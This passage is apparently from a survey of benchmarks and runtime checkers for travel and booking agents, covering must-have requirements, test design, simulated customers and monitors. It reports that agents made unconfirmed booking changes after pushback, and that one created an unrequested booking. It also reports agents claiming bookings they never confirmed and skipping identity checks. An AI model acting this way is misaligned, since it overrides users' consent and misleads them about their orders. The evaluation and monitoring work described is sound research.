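In the ride example, an agent using local weighting might ask about the arrival time and learn that the user would prefer 14:00 but the event doesn't start until 14:30. It would then give the arrival time requirement a low weight and consider ride D first.

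Two other methods ignore the user's priorities. Greedy relaxation drops the requirement whose removal leaves the fewest matching cars, but at least one. Solver-style repair uses software to find conflicting requirements and suggest a change that resolves the conflict. The table shows how often each method dropped the right requirement with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Method | Four requirements, only one can solve the conflict | Four requirements, any one can | Two requirements, either one can |
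|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46.3% | 55.0% | 63.4% |
| Global weighting | 65.9% | 40.0% | 65.9% |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.8% | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Greedy relaxation | 43.9% | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Solver-style repair | 14.6% | 10.0% | 22.0% |

(The paper's description and its results use opposite labels for the last two settings. The number of requirements that the agents recorded shows which is which.)

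The middle column best tests whether an agent understands the user's priorities. When relaxing only one of the requirements would resolve the conflict, an agent could find it by trying each in turn, without knowing anything about the user. When relaxing any of the four would work, a random guess picks the right one 25% of the time. Local weighting picked the right one more than twice as often, and it recommended the right car in 47.5% of cases, compared with 25.0% for global weighting.

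That advantage did not extend to the other two models. In the same setting, local weighting found the right requirement in 25.0% of cases with Gemma-2-9B and 20.0% with Llama-3-8B, no better than guessing. Global weighting did better with Gemma, at 42.5%, and about the same as local weighting with Llama, at 22.5%.

Many errors happened before the agent compared any priorities. In every request, no car meets all the requirements, so an agent that finds a match without dropping a requirement has missed or misrecorded something. With pairwise ranking, Qwen3-8B found such a match in 30–37% of cases. In a real service, the user would receive a car that fails a must-have, and the agent would not have detected the conflict.

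Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on some of the requests and tested it on the rest. The share of correctly dropped requirements rose from 44% to 52% with local weighting and from 40% to 56% with global weighting. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 25 requests, in which case the gains are two and four requests.

Even the best of these results would not justify dropping a requirement without asking. The user still needs the least important must-have, and the agents misidentified it in at least a third of cases. Their estimates of the user's priorities are more useful for deciding which compromise to propose first. Larger models may estimate priorities better, but *AWARE-US* tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

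### Fallbacks that the user reveals only when asked

Users often have a second choice but see no reason to mention it unless the first is unavailable. *ACCORD* (2026) tests whether agents discover this second choice, using 100 shopping tasks based on WebShop and 100 travel tasks. A language model plays the customer. Some requirements are impossible to meet, and the customer reveals the fallback only after the agent reports the problem. For example, one traveller wants to upgrade to business class for less than $150 but would settle for $200.

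In the travel tasks, only one option in each category meets the fallback and all the other requirements. Each impossible requirement also has a distractor, an option that meets all the traveller's other requirements but fails the fallback. For the upgrade, this could be a flight that is right in every other way but charges $250 for business class. The distractor keeps an agent from identifying the right flight just by matching the other requirements, so the agent has to report the problem and hear the fallback, or guess.

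The scores below are for runs the agents completed. A hidden requirement is one that the customer states only when asked, and that an available option meets.

| Model | Travel, hidden requirements met | Travel, fallbacks met | Shopping, hidden requirements met | Shopping, fallbacks met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 61.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 67.4% |
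| GPT-5.1 | 67.9% | 49.1% | 79.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 46.0% | 73.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3% | 42.1% | 73.7% | 67.9% |

In the travel tasks, every model scored 19 to 30 points lower on fallbacks than on hidden requirements. So the models were better at asking what the user wants than at reporting that no option meets every must-have and settling on an alternative.

The gap is smaller in shopping, and for Claude it disappears. One likely reason is that the shopping tasks have no product designed as a distractor. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the customer no messages in at least half of its completed shopping runs, yet it met 67.4% of the fallbacks, so it must have met some of them without learning what they were. The travel scores are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can handle an unavailable requirement.

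The simulated customer did not always follow its script. In checks of its travel conversations, it withheld the fallback until the right moment 87.5% of the time and accepted it when appropriate 88.9% of the time. Revealing a fallback too early makes a task easier, while refusing one makes it harder, so the net effect on the scores is unclear.

*ACCORD* also tested a prompt that required the agent to state before every step whether it was unsure what the user wanted, and to ask the user if so. Claude's score on travel fallbacks stayed at 61.4%, and GPT-5.1's rose by 3 points. Llama asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%. An agent may ask more questions at the start and still not recognise when a search result means it should ask the user.

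### Scoring requests that cannot be met

Of the 1,200 requests in ATLAS-Bench, the test of local search, 196 have must-haves that contradict each other. The agent cannot ask the user anything, so the correct response is to abstain. Zhang and colleagues count a place that breaks a must-have as unacceptable even if the agent discloses the problem. Offering a near miss and labelling it as one therefore fails in ATLAS-Bench, but it could start a successful conversation in *ACCORD*. In *AWARE-US*, an agent that abstained would fail, because the agent has to recommend something. Each rule suits its own setting, but a model trained on only one of these tests could learn the wrong response for the others.

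The main constraint satisfaction rate in ATLAS-Bench gives no credit for correctly refusing an impossible request. The rate is the number of requirements met by acceptable recommendations, divided by the number that apply to all recommendations. Suppose an impossible request has three requirements and the agent recommends a place that meets two. Because that recommendation isn't acceptable, it adds three to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the rate falls. A refusal changes neither number, whether the request is impossible or one of the other 1,004, so the rate alone does not distinguish a correct refusal from a needless one.

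Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents correctly refused impossible requests, averaged over 14 model configurations. Agents correctly refused 87.5% of these requests in Chaoyang, a dense district of Beijing with about 344,000 places in the database, but only 75.6% in Dabancheng, a district of Urumqi with 2,270. In the remaining cases, they recommended an unsuitable place or otherwise failed to refuse properly.

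Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents with few places to choose from may settle for an unsuitable one. But the requests also differed, with 26.3% of all requests in Dabancheng including a must-have that only reviews could confirm, such as quietness, compared with 12.8% in Chaoyang. Agents may have found it harder to tell that no place qualified when they had only a handful of reviews to go on. Giving agents the same impossible requests with more and fewer places in the database would separate the two explanations.

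## Test designs that expose or hide violations

A test's design can make results hard to interpret, as in the comparison of Chaoyang and Dabancheng. An agent can appear to follow requirements because the test gives it no reason to break them, or appear to break them because the answer key is wrong.

### Distractors that fail one requirement

Suppose a test of the Lyon request offers a non-smoking room at €130 with breakfast and the best reviews, and two less appealing smoking rooms at €190. An agent that ignores the price limit and picks the best-reviewed room will pass. To catch it, the test needs a distractor that breaks only the price limit and looks better in other ways, such as the €165 room with breakfast and excellent reviews. Booking that room would also show which requirement the agent broke.

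Ju and colleagues in FTF-Bench and Liu in SovereignPA-Bench both build in this kind of temptation.

When an order has several parts, adding distractors can accidentally create a second correct answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this in CRAB-Bench with a constraint graph. Each task has four nodes: the outbound flight, the return flight, the hotel and an attraction. Each node has properties whose values come from a fixed list, such as morning, midday or night for a flight's departure time. Edges represent conditions that link bookings, such as a total budget or a hotel check-in that has to follow the flight's arrival.

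A program then fills the database in three steps:

1. A constraint solver finds between one and four complete trips that meet every condition. These are the seed solutions.
2. For each condition on a single booking, the program adds bookings that break it but meet the other conditions on that booking. If the user needs a morning flight, it adds midday and night flights that are otherwise suitable.
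3. It adds bookings that are acceptable on their own but fit into no valid trip, such as a $400 hotel when the budget is $700 and every suitable flight costs $350.

Each addition in the third step can change which remaining candidates are safe to add, so the program rechecks them every time. For example, a hotel with rooms only from 24 June fits no trip if every suitable flight arrives on the 21st. But if the program later added a flight arriving on the 24th, the two could form a valid trip that nobody intended.

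Each of the 50 hardest tasks has one valid trip and about 2,034 distractor bookings on average. Wang and colleagues give this ratio as 0.05%, which understates the difficulty because it divides complete trips by individual bookings. With around 500 candidates for each of the four bookings, there are more than 60 billion possible combinations, so an agent is very unlikely to pass by luck. The 50 easiest tasks each start from four seed solutions, whose parts can be recombined into about 53 valid trips on average.

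CRAB-Bench measures whether an agent can find a valid trip among many near misses more than whether it resists a tempting invalid one, because the program does not try to make the distractors more attractive than the valid bookings.

### What counts as a failure in CRAB-Bench

Wang and colleagues tested four agents with two kinds of customer, both simulated. The cooperative customer behaves much like the simulated customers in τ-bench. The more realistic one may be terse or impatient, reveals details only when the agent asks, and corrects mistakes without helping the agent recover.

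| Agent | Correct bookings, cooperative | Correct bookings, realistic | All checks passed, cooperative | All checks passed, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 73% | 75% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 62% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 47% | 28% | 45% | 20% |

The realistic customer lowered the share of correct bookings by 14 to 20 percentage points. Of 356 failures with an incorrect database, only 23%, or about 82, were trips that broke the user's requirements. Another 37% came from agents that could not handle the payment, 25% from customers who gave up early, and 6% from trips that the agent only partly booked.

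The rates with the realistic customer imply about 362 failures in 800 attempts, so the 356 failures probably come from those runs. If they do, about 45% of attempts ended with an incorrect database, but only about 10% ended with a trip that broke a requirement. Treating the 45% as a violation rate would overstate violations more than fourfold.

The number of distractors is also a poor guide to difficulty. Wang and colleagues compared tasks that had a fixed departure date with tasks that allowed a five-day window. Both groups had about 2,000 distractors, but the flexible tasks averaged 5.5 active conditions linking the bookings, compared with 2.5 for the fixed-date tasks. The best agent passed 61.5% of the fixed-date tasks and 33.3% of the flexible ones. These percentages are consistent with groups of 26 and 24 tasks, so they are imprecise, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

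### Paired versions that change one thing

A fairer comparison changes only one part of the task. Liu's test uses nine changed versions of each situation, and an automated check confirms that each differs from the control in exactly one part of what the agent sees. A confusing hotel page is equally confusing in both runs, so it can't cause a difference between them.

All 17 models worked through the same situations, so the paired runs are not independent. One confusing situation could make 17 runs fail for the same reason. To estimate the margin of error, Liu therefore repeatedly draws a random sample of whole situations and recalculates the result. Drawing individual runs instead would make the results look more certain than they are.

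Adding a requirement partway through a task both interrupts the agent and gives it new information. The reminder version controls for the interruption, because the user interrupts at the same point but adds nothing new.

The result of a paired test also depends on how strong the change was. A more insistent countdown banner might have had a larger effect than the one in this test.

### Reference agents

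An agent may fail because the task is impossible or the scoring software has a fault. To rule out these causes, Liu wrote six simple rule-based programs that receive the same information as the language models and act through the same pages. Two do everything correctly, except that one asks too many questions. The other four have deliberate defects.

| Program | How it behaves | Overall success |
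|---|---|---|
| Careful | Follows the newest preference and asks only when necessary | 100% |
| Ask-always | Asks the user before every step | 100% |
| Overshare | Fills in personal details that the service does not need | 91% |
| Stale-follower | Follows an outdated preference | 90% |
| No-ask | Never asks the user anything | 51% |
| Naive | Takes the top result and accepts the page's defaults | 0% |

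The careful program shows that the tasks can be solved, and the defective programs are used to check the scoring. Stale-follower, one of the defective programs, scored 0% in the version with an outdated preference and 100% in the control and the other eight versions, so the scoring penalises this defect only where it should. If Stale-follower had also lost points in the version with a countdown banner, the scoring would have been wrong.

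These programs have a list linking phrases in the requests to attributes on the pages. Their success therefore shows that the agent has enough information, but not that every reader would interpret the wording the same way.

A seed solution is weaker proof that a task is possible, because CRAB-Bench's solver works directly with the bookings and never has to talk to the customer or take a payment, even though payment problems were the most common cause of an incorrect database. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 88% with the cooperative customer, which shows that most of the tasks are possible. A reference agent using the same tools as the tested agents would show whether all of them are.

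### Requests with no valid option

Every CRAB-Bench task has a solution, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would book something when it should stop. FTF-Bench, ATLAS-Bench and SovereignPA-Bench test for this mistake with impossible requests. Zhang and colleagues create their impossible requests deliberately, by recording whether the requirements in a request are compatible, in tension, contradictory or dependent on one another.

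An agent that never orders anything gets every unsolvable request right, so a test also needs enough solvable ones and should report how many orders each agent placed. In Liu's test, an agent that ordered nothing would make the correct choice about 12% of the time, and OLMo-3.1-32B did so only 13% of the time. In 678 of its 1,510 runs (45%), OLMo told the user about a booking it had never confirmed.

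An unconfirmed booking can't break the user's requirement, so OLMo's low violation rate is misleading. With an outdated preference in the log, OLMo broke the requirement in 10% of runs and gpt-oss-120B in 17%, but gpt-oss-120B made the correct choice five times as often overall. Dividing violations by the number of orders placed would give a fairer comparison.

### Repeated attempts and pass^k

Language models can respond differently to the same request, so one attempt per task may catch an agent on a good or bad day. Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures that have confusingly similar names. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

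pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts (pass@4), but only a 66% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). Pass^k is more relevant for bookings because a user who pays for four trips needs all of them to be booked correctly.

DeepSeek V3.2 passed 61% of single attempts with CRAB-Bench's realistic customer, but Wang and colleagues report that its pass^4, the rate at which four attempts at the same task all succeed, was 12%. Pass^4 would be 61% if the agent always solved the same 61% of tasks and never solved the others, and 14% if every attempt at every task had a 61% chance of success. The reported figure is close to the second case, so if both results come from the same tasks and the same kind of customer, the failures were spread across most of the tasks rather than confined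 to a few hard ones.

Average scores can hide this inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4's solve rate stayed between 66.1% and 68.8% over five runs of *COMPASS*, but the agent could have failed different trips each time. To measure reliability on must-haves, researchers could report the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no must-have in any of k attempts. pass^k also counts other failures, such as an unpaid booking.

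Rerunning a test does not correct for an unusual choice of situations. When Liu tested Gemma-4-26B-A4B three times, its success rates were 40%, 39% and 40%. But the margin of error from the choice of situations was 34% to 45%, so adding new situations would improve the precision of the estimate more than adding runs would.

### Correct orders that hide a broken rule

A final-state check can fail to detect that the agent skipped a step the user or the business required. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) measured how often this happens with one rule from τ-bench's airline policy. The rule requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking.

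Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to resist the agent's first request for confirmation, with a reply such as "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again. An agent could therefore complete every task properly by asking twice.

In the first run, an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks. It still received full reward in eight of them because the final database was correct. Over three runs, the agent made an unconfirmed change in 29 of 128 completed attempts. GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 tasks. In one of those, it responded to pushback by creating a booking the customer had never requested.

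With the usual cooperative customers, Haiku waited for a yes before every change in all 50 tasks. From this ordinary test alone, it would have seemed to follow the rule reliably.

Sikaroudi also tested a restricted agent that could use the booking tools only when the customer's latest message contained "yes" or a similar word. It made no unconfirmed changes, but the design guarantees this, because the same word test controls the tools and defines a violation. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one". The failures of the unrestricted agents are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of their unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or had not confirmed anything, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

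The restriction had no clear effect on task success. With Haiku, the restricted agent passed 105 of 128 attempts and the ordinary one passed 112. With GPT-4.1, the restricted agent passed 22 of 50 tasks and the ordinary one passed 20.

These changes broke an airline policy rather than a condition on the trip. But if a user insists on approving every charge, confirmation is also a must-have requirement, and only checking the agent's trace can show whether it got that confirmation.

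Trace checks can also find far more breaches than a customer would care about. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check recorded conversations against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had earned a perfect outcome score in 58 of the conversations checked from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. AgentPex found at least one procedural breach in 48 of those 58 (83%).

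Many of the breaches were minor. Of the 723 that AgentPex found across all of Claude's conversations, 449 involved writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one conversation, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate flights but broke a ban on subjective comments by saying that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex also marked Claude down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, a step in a plan predicted by another language model.

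Among the more serious breaches, OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing an account. The 83% therefore shows how often a run with a perfect outcome score still broke some instruction, not how often agents break a user's must-haves. To estimate the latter, a trace check has to report each rule separately and distinguish a missing confirmation from a stray compliment.

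Human reviewers confirmed all 13 breaches that Sharma and colleagues gave them. However, they all came from telecom conversations and involved a single type of rule, so the check is weak evidence of AgentPex's accuracy on bookings.

### Simulated customers that go off script

A simulated customer can do part of the agent's work. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the customer wants a double room in a city-centre guesthouse but can accept any accommodation in the centre if there are none. The customer should then ask for somewhere expensive and, if several places remain, tell the agent to choose the one with the lowest total price.

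The agent found no guesthouse and offered two expensive hotels, the Gonville at £147 and the University Arms at £237. The customer immediately picked the Gonville because it was cheaper. The booking was correct and the task counted as a success, but the customer had skipped the required steps and done the comparison for the agent. The test therefore did not measure whether the agent could apply the customer's preferences itself.

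Zheng and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for errors by the simulated customer in successful conversations. With five existing simulation methods, 48–61% of these conversations contained at least one error. Their own method, which updates a list of the customer's unfinished goals after each message, reduced the share to 33.6%. The judge counts any departure from the script as an error, so the agent might have succeeded in many of these conversations anyway.

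Errors by the simulated customer can also lower an agent's score. Zheng and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the method of simulating the customer. With Qwen3-30B playing the customer, the agent's success rate on retail tasks rose from 44.6% with the standard method to 61.1% with theirs. On airline tasks it hardly changed, from 42.0% to 42.4%.

The annotators who reviewed 198 customer replies from *COMPASS* also found factual errors in about 12 of them (6.1%). The replies came from 45 conversations, so up to 27% of the conversations contained an error. If a reply gave the wrong travel date, for example, the agent could book a trip that the checker rejects.

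The agent's style can change how many mistakes the simulated customer makes. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers 500 sets of instructions with several bookings and fallback options. One customer had to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but skipped to Friday after Monday failed.

A simulated customer based on Qwen3-235B followed its instructions correctly in 62.8% of cases when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The repeated details apparently reminded the customer of what it had already tried. A test that compares two agents could therefore favour the one with more informative replies, even if both respect must-haves equally well.

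Teja and colleagues reduced this effect by making the customer keep a written record of its attempts and use it to decide what to do next. The customer's success rate then stayed between 90.6% and 96.0% across five styles of assistant. The instructions averaged about 929 words and required at least 11 steps, so the effect is probably smaller in a simple hotel booking.

### Faulty answer keys

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for the full set of 50 airline tasks, reports that 24 of them have known problems in the grading or the task description. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some requests are impossible because they involve dates in the past. Other answer keys require the agent to cancel a flight when the airline's policy forbids it, so the agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

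Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 are faulty, so an agent that solved only the 26 sound ones would score 52%. The 13 agents on the leaderboard for the full set scored between 21.3% and 58.8%. Scores on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers only the sound tasks, range from 32.1% to 83.1%. The two leaderboards may not list the same agents, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much the faulty tasks lowered any agent's score. But faulty tasks probably caused some of the failures behind GPT-4o's low early score on the airline tasks.

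Faults like these are hard to avoid in a test with thousands of tasks. Checking the tasks that every strong agent fails is an easy way to find them, since a wrong answer key will often make all of those agents fail.

### Screenshots, simulated shops and live sites

In a screenshot test such as FTF-Bench, the model chooses among options shown in a single image. This tests whether it can read the options, understand the request and put the must-haves first. It doesn't test whether an agent would open another page to check the smoking rule or place the right order. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe ATLAS-Bench as a test of one component of planning, because its agents search for a place but don't plan a whole trip.

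In *WorldTravel*, agents search with tools that return screenshots of booking sites, guides, menus and transport tables. They have to notice details such as a greyed-out button or a sold-out label, and combine facts from several pages. If the tools returned neatly labelled data instead, an agent could learn to rely on the labels and then struggle on a real site.

Simulated shops also test searching, and many let the agent place an order. The data stay fixed, so researchers can repeat a task, change one detail and list every valid option. *COMPASS* uses real offers, which makes the choices realistic, but its tools return clean, structured results. Real web pages are messier, so an agent that respects a price limit in the simulation may still misread the price on a live site.

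Tests on live services include those messy pages, but they are harder to repeat and score. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) tested an agent called UI-TARS-7B on a physical phone, with 62 tasks in apps such as Didi and the Chinese travel app Xiecheng. One task was to book a second-class ticket on the earliest train the next morning from Guangzhou South to Shenzhen North, stopping at the confirmation page.

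Stopping at that page avoids paying for a ticket, but it leaves completed orders untested. The correct train can change from day to day, so a fixed answer key would not work. Two people labelled each recording as a success or failure, and a third settled disagreements. A failure label alone doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong class, chose the wrong train or never reached the page.

*COMPASS* suggests comparing agents with one another when it is impossible to list every valid option on a live site. This comparison could show which agent found the cheapest trip, but it would not measure violations, because one agent would still rank first even if all of them broke the price limit. Each must-have would need its own check against the page the agent saw.

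Simulated shops are therefore the best setting for estimating violation rates, because they can combine real choices, completed orders and a full answer key. A smaller number of live attempts could then show whether the same agents do worse on real pages.

### Design features and the errors they prevent

| Design feature | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Distractors that break one must-have but look better otherwise | An agent that ignores the must-have passes because the most attractive option is valid |
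| Few valid options among many | An agent passes by luck |
| Paired versions that change one thing | Differences between tasks look like the effect of the change |
| Rule-based reference agents | Impossible tasks or faulty scoring count against the agent |
| Requests with no valid option | An agent that always orders looks reliable |
| Violations counted separately, with the number of orders placed | Payment failures look like violations, or an agent that rarely orders looks careful |
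| Repeated attempts, reported as pass^k | A good average hides inconsistent behaviour |
| Trace checks and customers who push back | A correct final order hides a skipped confirmation |
| Audits of simulated customers | The customer's mistakes raise or lower the agent's score |
| Human review of answer keys | A correct order counts as a failure, or a forbidden one as a success |

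## Checking requirements before the order is placed

Comparing an order with the user's must-haves is useful for more than scoring. If software makes the comparison before the agent calls a write tool, the agent can still change the order and the user owes nothing. For the Lyon request, such a checker would work in four steps:

1. It extracts the must-haves from the user's message.
2. While the agent searches, it records relevant facts from the tool results, such as prices and smoking rules.
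3. When the agent tries to book a room, it holds the call back and compares it with the must-haves.
4. It lets the booking through, returns it to the agent with a reason, or asks the user.

Checking requirements before the order is placed works with any model and doesn't need training such as FTF-RL. It can also block an order, unlike the checklist and page filter in SovereignPA-Bench, which only changed what agents read.

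### A monitor for travel bookings

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning and tool calls while the model works. Most checks run in parallel with the model, so they barely slow down a run without errors, but calls that change a record must wait for the result of a check. If the model needs more than five corrections, the system stops and returns no solution.

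For travel tasks from VitaBench, interwhen has a monitor that uses language models for three jobs. An extractor splits the request into requirements that the monitor can check one at a time against a single booking. For example, "Book 2 rooms for 3 nights" becomes a number of rooms and a length of stay. The extractor also converts "next Saturday" to a date and keeps any conditions, such as wanting a hotel only if it rains. A note-taker then records the facts from each search result that are relevant to these requirements.

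Finally, a judge compares the proposed booking with one requirement at a time, using the notes, and gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the Lyon request |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The booking is compatible with the requirement | The room costs €130 a night |
| Violated | The evidence clearly contradicts the requirement | The room costs €165 a night |
| Undetermined | The notes lack the evidence, or the requirement doesn't apply to this booking | The agent never opened the page with the smoking rule |

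The monitor sends the booking back with feedback if it finds a violation, but lets the agent continue if it can't determine whether a requirement is met. An agent that never looks up the smoking rule can therefore book a smoking room without the monitor blocking it.

Blocking every undetermined booking would not work either. The agent could never buy a train ticket, because the hotel's smoking rule doesn't apply to tickets and the verdict would be undetermined. Separate verdicts for "not applicable" and "no evidence" would solve this. The monitor could ignore "not applicable" and respond to "no evidence" by telling the agent to open the room's page. If the page doesn't help, the monitor could ask the user.

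The extractor also has no separate category for wishes. Its instructions cover everything the agent "must satisfy", and list both "cheapest option" and "under 500/night" as examples of price requirements. If the extractor drops the words "if possible" from the Lyon request, breakfast becomes a must-have.

### Effect and cost

Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen with agents that received the whole request at the start and could not ask the user anything. The results therefore cover letting bookings through and returning them, but not asking the user. These are averages over four attempts:

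| Model | Tasks passed, without interwhen | Tasks passed, with interwhen | Individual checks passed, without | Individual checks passed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 23.5% | 27.8% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 85.6% | 88.0% |

All three models improved, but even GPT-5.4 failed 42.3% of tasks. The gains come from interwhen's full set of checks, which includes rules based on earlier failures and a test of whether the agent has done everything the user requested. The booking monitor's contribution is unknown, and some of the improvement may come from agents finishing trips they would otherwise have left incomplete. The results have no margins of error, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

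The number of tokens these models use is also unknown. If each requirement gets a separate verdict for each booking, a request with ten requirements and four bookings needs at least 40 verdicts, plus notes on the search results.

On customer-service tasks for a phone company, Qwen3's output was 97–105% of its usual length with the full set of checks, and writing the checking code cost about $2. But code did most of the checking, so a monitor that uses a language model to check every requirement will probably cost more.

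Checks can also block acceptable actions. On a general test of agent safety, interwhen's strictest checks raised the safety score from 48.75% to 72.31%, but they lowered the helpfulness score from 98.24% to 89.26% on tasks that agents could complete safely.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Bhat and colleagues use a simple probability model to work out when checking helps. Suppose an agent has broken a rule and would correct itself at the next step with probability γ. With a checker, the probability of a correction becomes

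b = βφ + (1 − β)γ

β is the share of violations that the checker catches, and φ is the chance that its feedback leads to a correction. If γ is 5%, β is 80% and φ is 70%, then b is 57%. A checker that misses one violation in five can therefore still be very useful.

False alarms are more of a problem, because an agent may respond by replacing a good booking with a bad one. In this model, a checker that never raises false alarms cannot lower compliance, as long as its feedback is at least as likely to fix a violation as leaving the agent alone. (The model also assumes that an agent following the rules is more likely to continue doing so than one breaking them is to recover.)

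Bhat and colleagues tested a checker on two phone-company rules that could be verified completely from the system's logs. The checker made no errors, and compliance rose from 62% to 100%. Hotel requirements are often harder to check, because the agent may not have found the relevant facts.

### ATLAS: planning with repeated checks

Some systems build checking into planning. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Google Cloud that writes travel plans but doesn't book anything. (It is separate from the ATLAS-Bench test.) A search agent collects options, and a Constraint Manager lists the conditions the plan must meet. These conditions come from the user's request, common sense and search results, which may include details such as a hotel's minimum stay.

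A Planner then writes a plan, and a Checker compares it with the list. If the plan is invalid, the Checker returns it to the Planner with an explanation. If no valid plan seems possible with the information available, a Search Advisor suggests what to look for next.

In one example, a user wanted a three-day trip from Pittsburgh to Baltimore for at most $1,200. The first search found only the outbound drive, and the Planner assumed the traveller could drive back. The Checker rejected this because the search results didn't cover the return journey. The Search Advisor suggested looking for flights, and the Planner wrote a new plan with flights in both directions. Unlike interwhen's monitor, ATLAS responded to missing evidence by searching again.

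Choi and colleagues tested the parts of ATLAS on 180 TravelPlanner tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Plans meeting every hard constraint | Plans passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| No checks or further searches | 38.9% | 17.8% |
| One check | 53.3% | 29.4% |
| Up to three checks | 61.7% | 31.1% |
| Up to five checks | 58.9% | 32.2% |
| Up to three checks and five further searches | 76.7% | 44.4% |
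| Full system without the Constraint Manager | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 74.4% | 44.4% |

Checking more than three times helped little unless the system also searched for more information. The first check may have helped less than it appears, because the same basic agent met every hard constraint in 46.6% of its plans in the paper's main results.

ATLAS typically took two to three times as long as the basic agent and produced 9 to 14 times as much output. It took a median of about four minutes to plan a three-day trip, which may be acceptable for a holiday but is far too slow for ordering a ride.

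### Source Code Agent: a procedure fixed in code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Source Code Agent, a system controlled by an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only for limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from a list. Before each choice, the program removes restaurants already in the plan, so the model cannot pick one twice. It also removes hotels whose minimum stay is longer than the visit.

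Qiu and colleagues report the following violations on 1,000 TravelPlanner tasks:

| System | Commonsense violations | Hard-constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 275 | 265 |
| Source Code Agent | 11 | 336 |

Commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, are the same for every trip, so a programmer can write them into a fixed procedure once. The user's conditions change with each request, so the program has to extract the budget or room type from the message and test the plan against it. Without that test, the program can follow every step correctly and still produce a plan that costs too much.

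Qiu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They say their program concentrates on unstated rules, and that adding tests for the user's own conditions would close the gap. But elsewhere they say the program already encodes all five types of hard constraint, so the reason for the increase from 265 to 336 is uncertain.

The totals also conflict with the reported pass rates. Only 54.44% of Source Code Agent's plans met every commonsense rule, which would mean at least 455 violations in 1,000 tasks, not 11. The pass rates correspond to whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of TravelPlanner's validation set, but not out of 1,000. A fairer comparison is therefore probably with ATLAS's results on those 180 tasks, using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4:

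| System | Plans meeting every commonsense rule | Plans meeting every hard constraint | Plans passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 37.8% | 38.9% | 23.3% |
| Source Code Agent | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% |

On this comparison, the fixed procedure helped with commonsense rules and made no difference to how many plans met all the user's must-haves.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether their system, Source Code Agent, did better only because it contained more rules. They gave three other systems the same rules as text and ran all four on 100 tasks. Source Code Agent scored 37.2, and ATLAS, the best of the others, scored 24.5. This suggests that enforcing rules in code works better than only stating them. However, it's unclear what these scores measure. They are supposed to be the average share of constraints met, but according to the main results, that would be about 71% for Source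 Code Agent.

Code is also well suited to enforcing company rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. For example, it stops an agent from opening a customer's order before confirming the customer's identity. In retail and airline tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%. The share of tasks the agent completed within the rules rose much less, from 71.8% to 75.2%. The restriction in *Concordat* similarly guaranteed confirmation but did not clearly improve task success.

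### What corrections reveal about causes

A checker can catch the €165 room in Lyon whether the agent misread the price limit, forgot it or gave more weight to the excellent reviews. A drop in violations therefore doesn't show which of these mistakes the agent was making.

Varying a checker's feedback would help show why an agent broke a requirement. The checker could return the booking with one of three messages: that it was rejected, that the user's limit is €140, or that the limit is €140 and this room costs €165. If the agent corrects the booking after a bare rejection, it probably already had the information it needed. If it corrects the booking only when told the limit, it had probably misread or forgotten the limit. If it also needs the price, it had probably misread the price or never checked it. The test should include several unsuitable rooms, so that an agent is unlikely to find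 the right one just by trying another.

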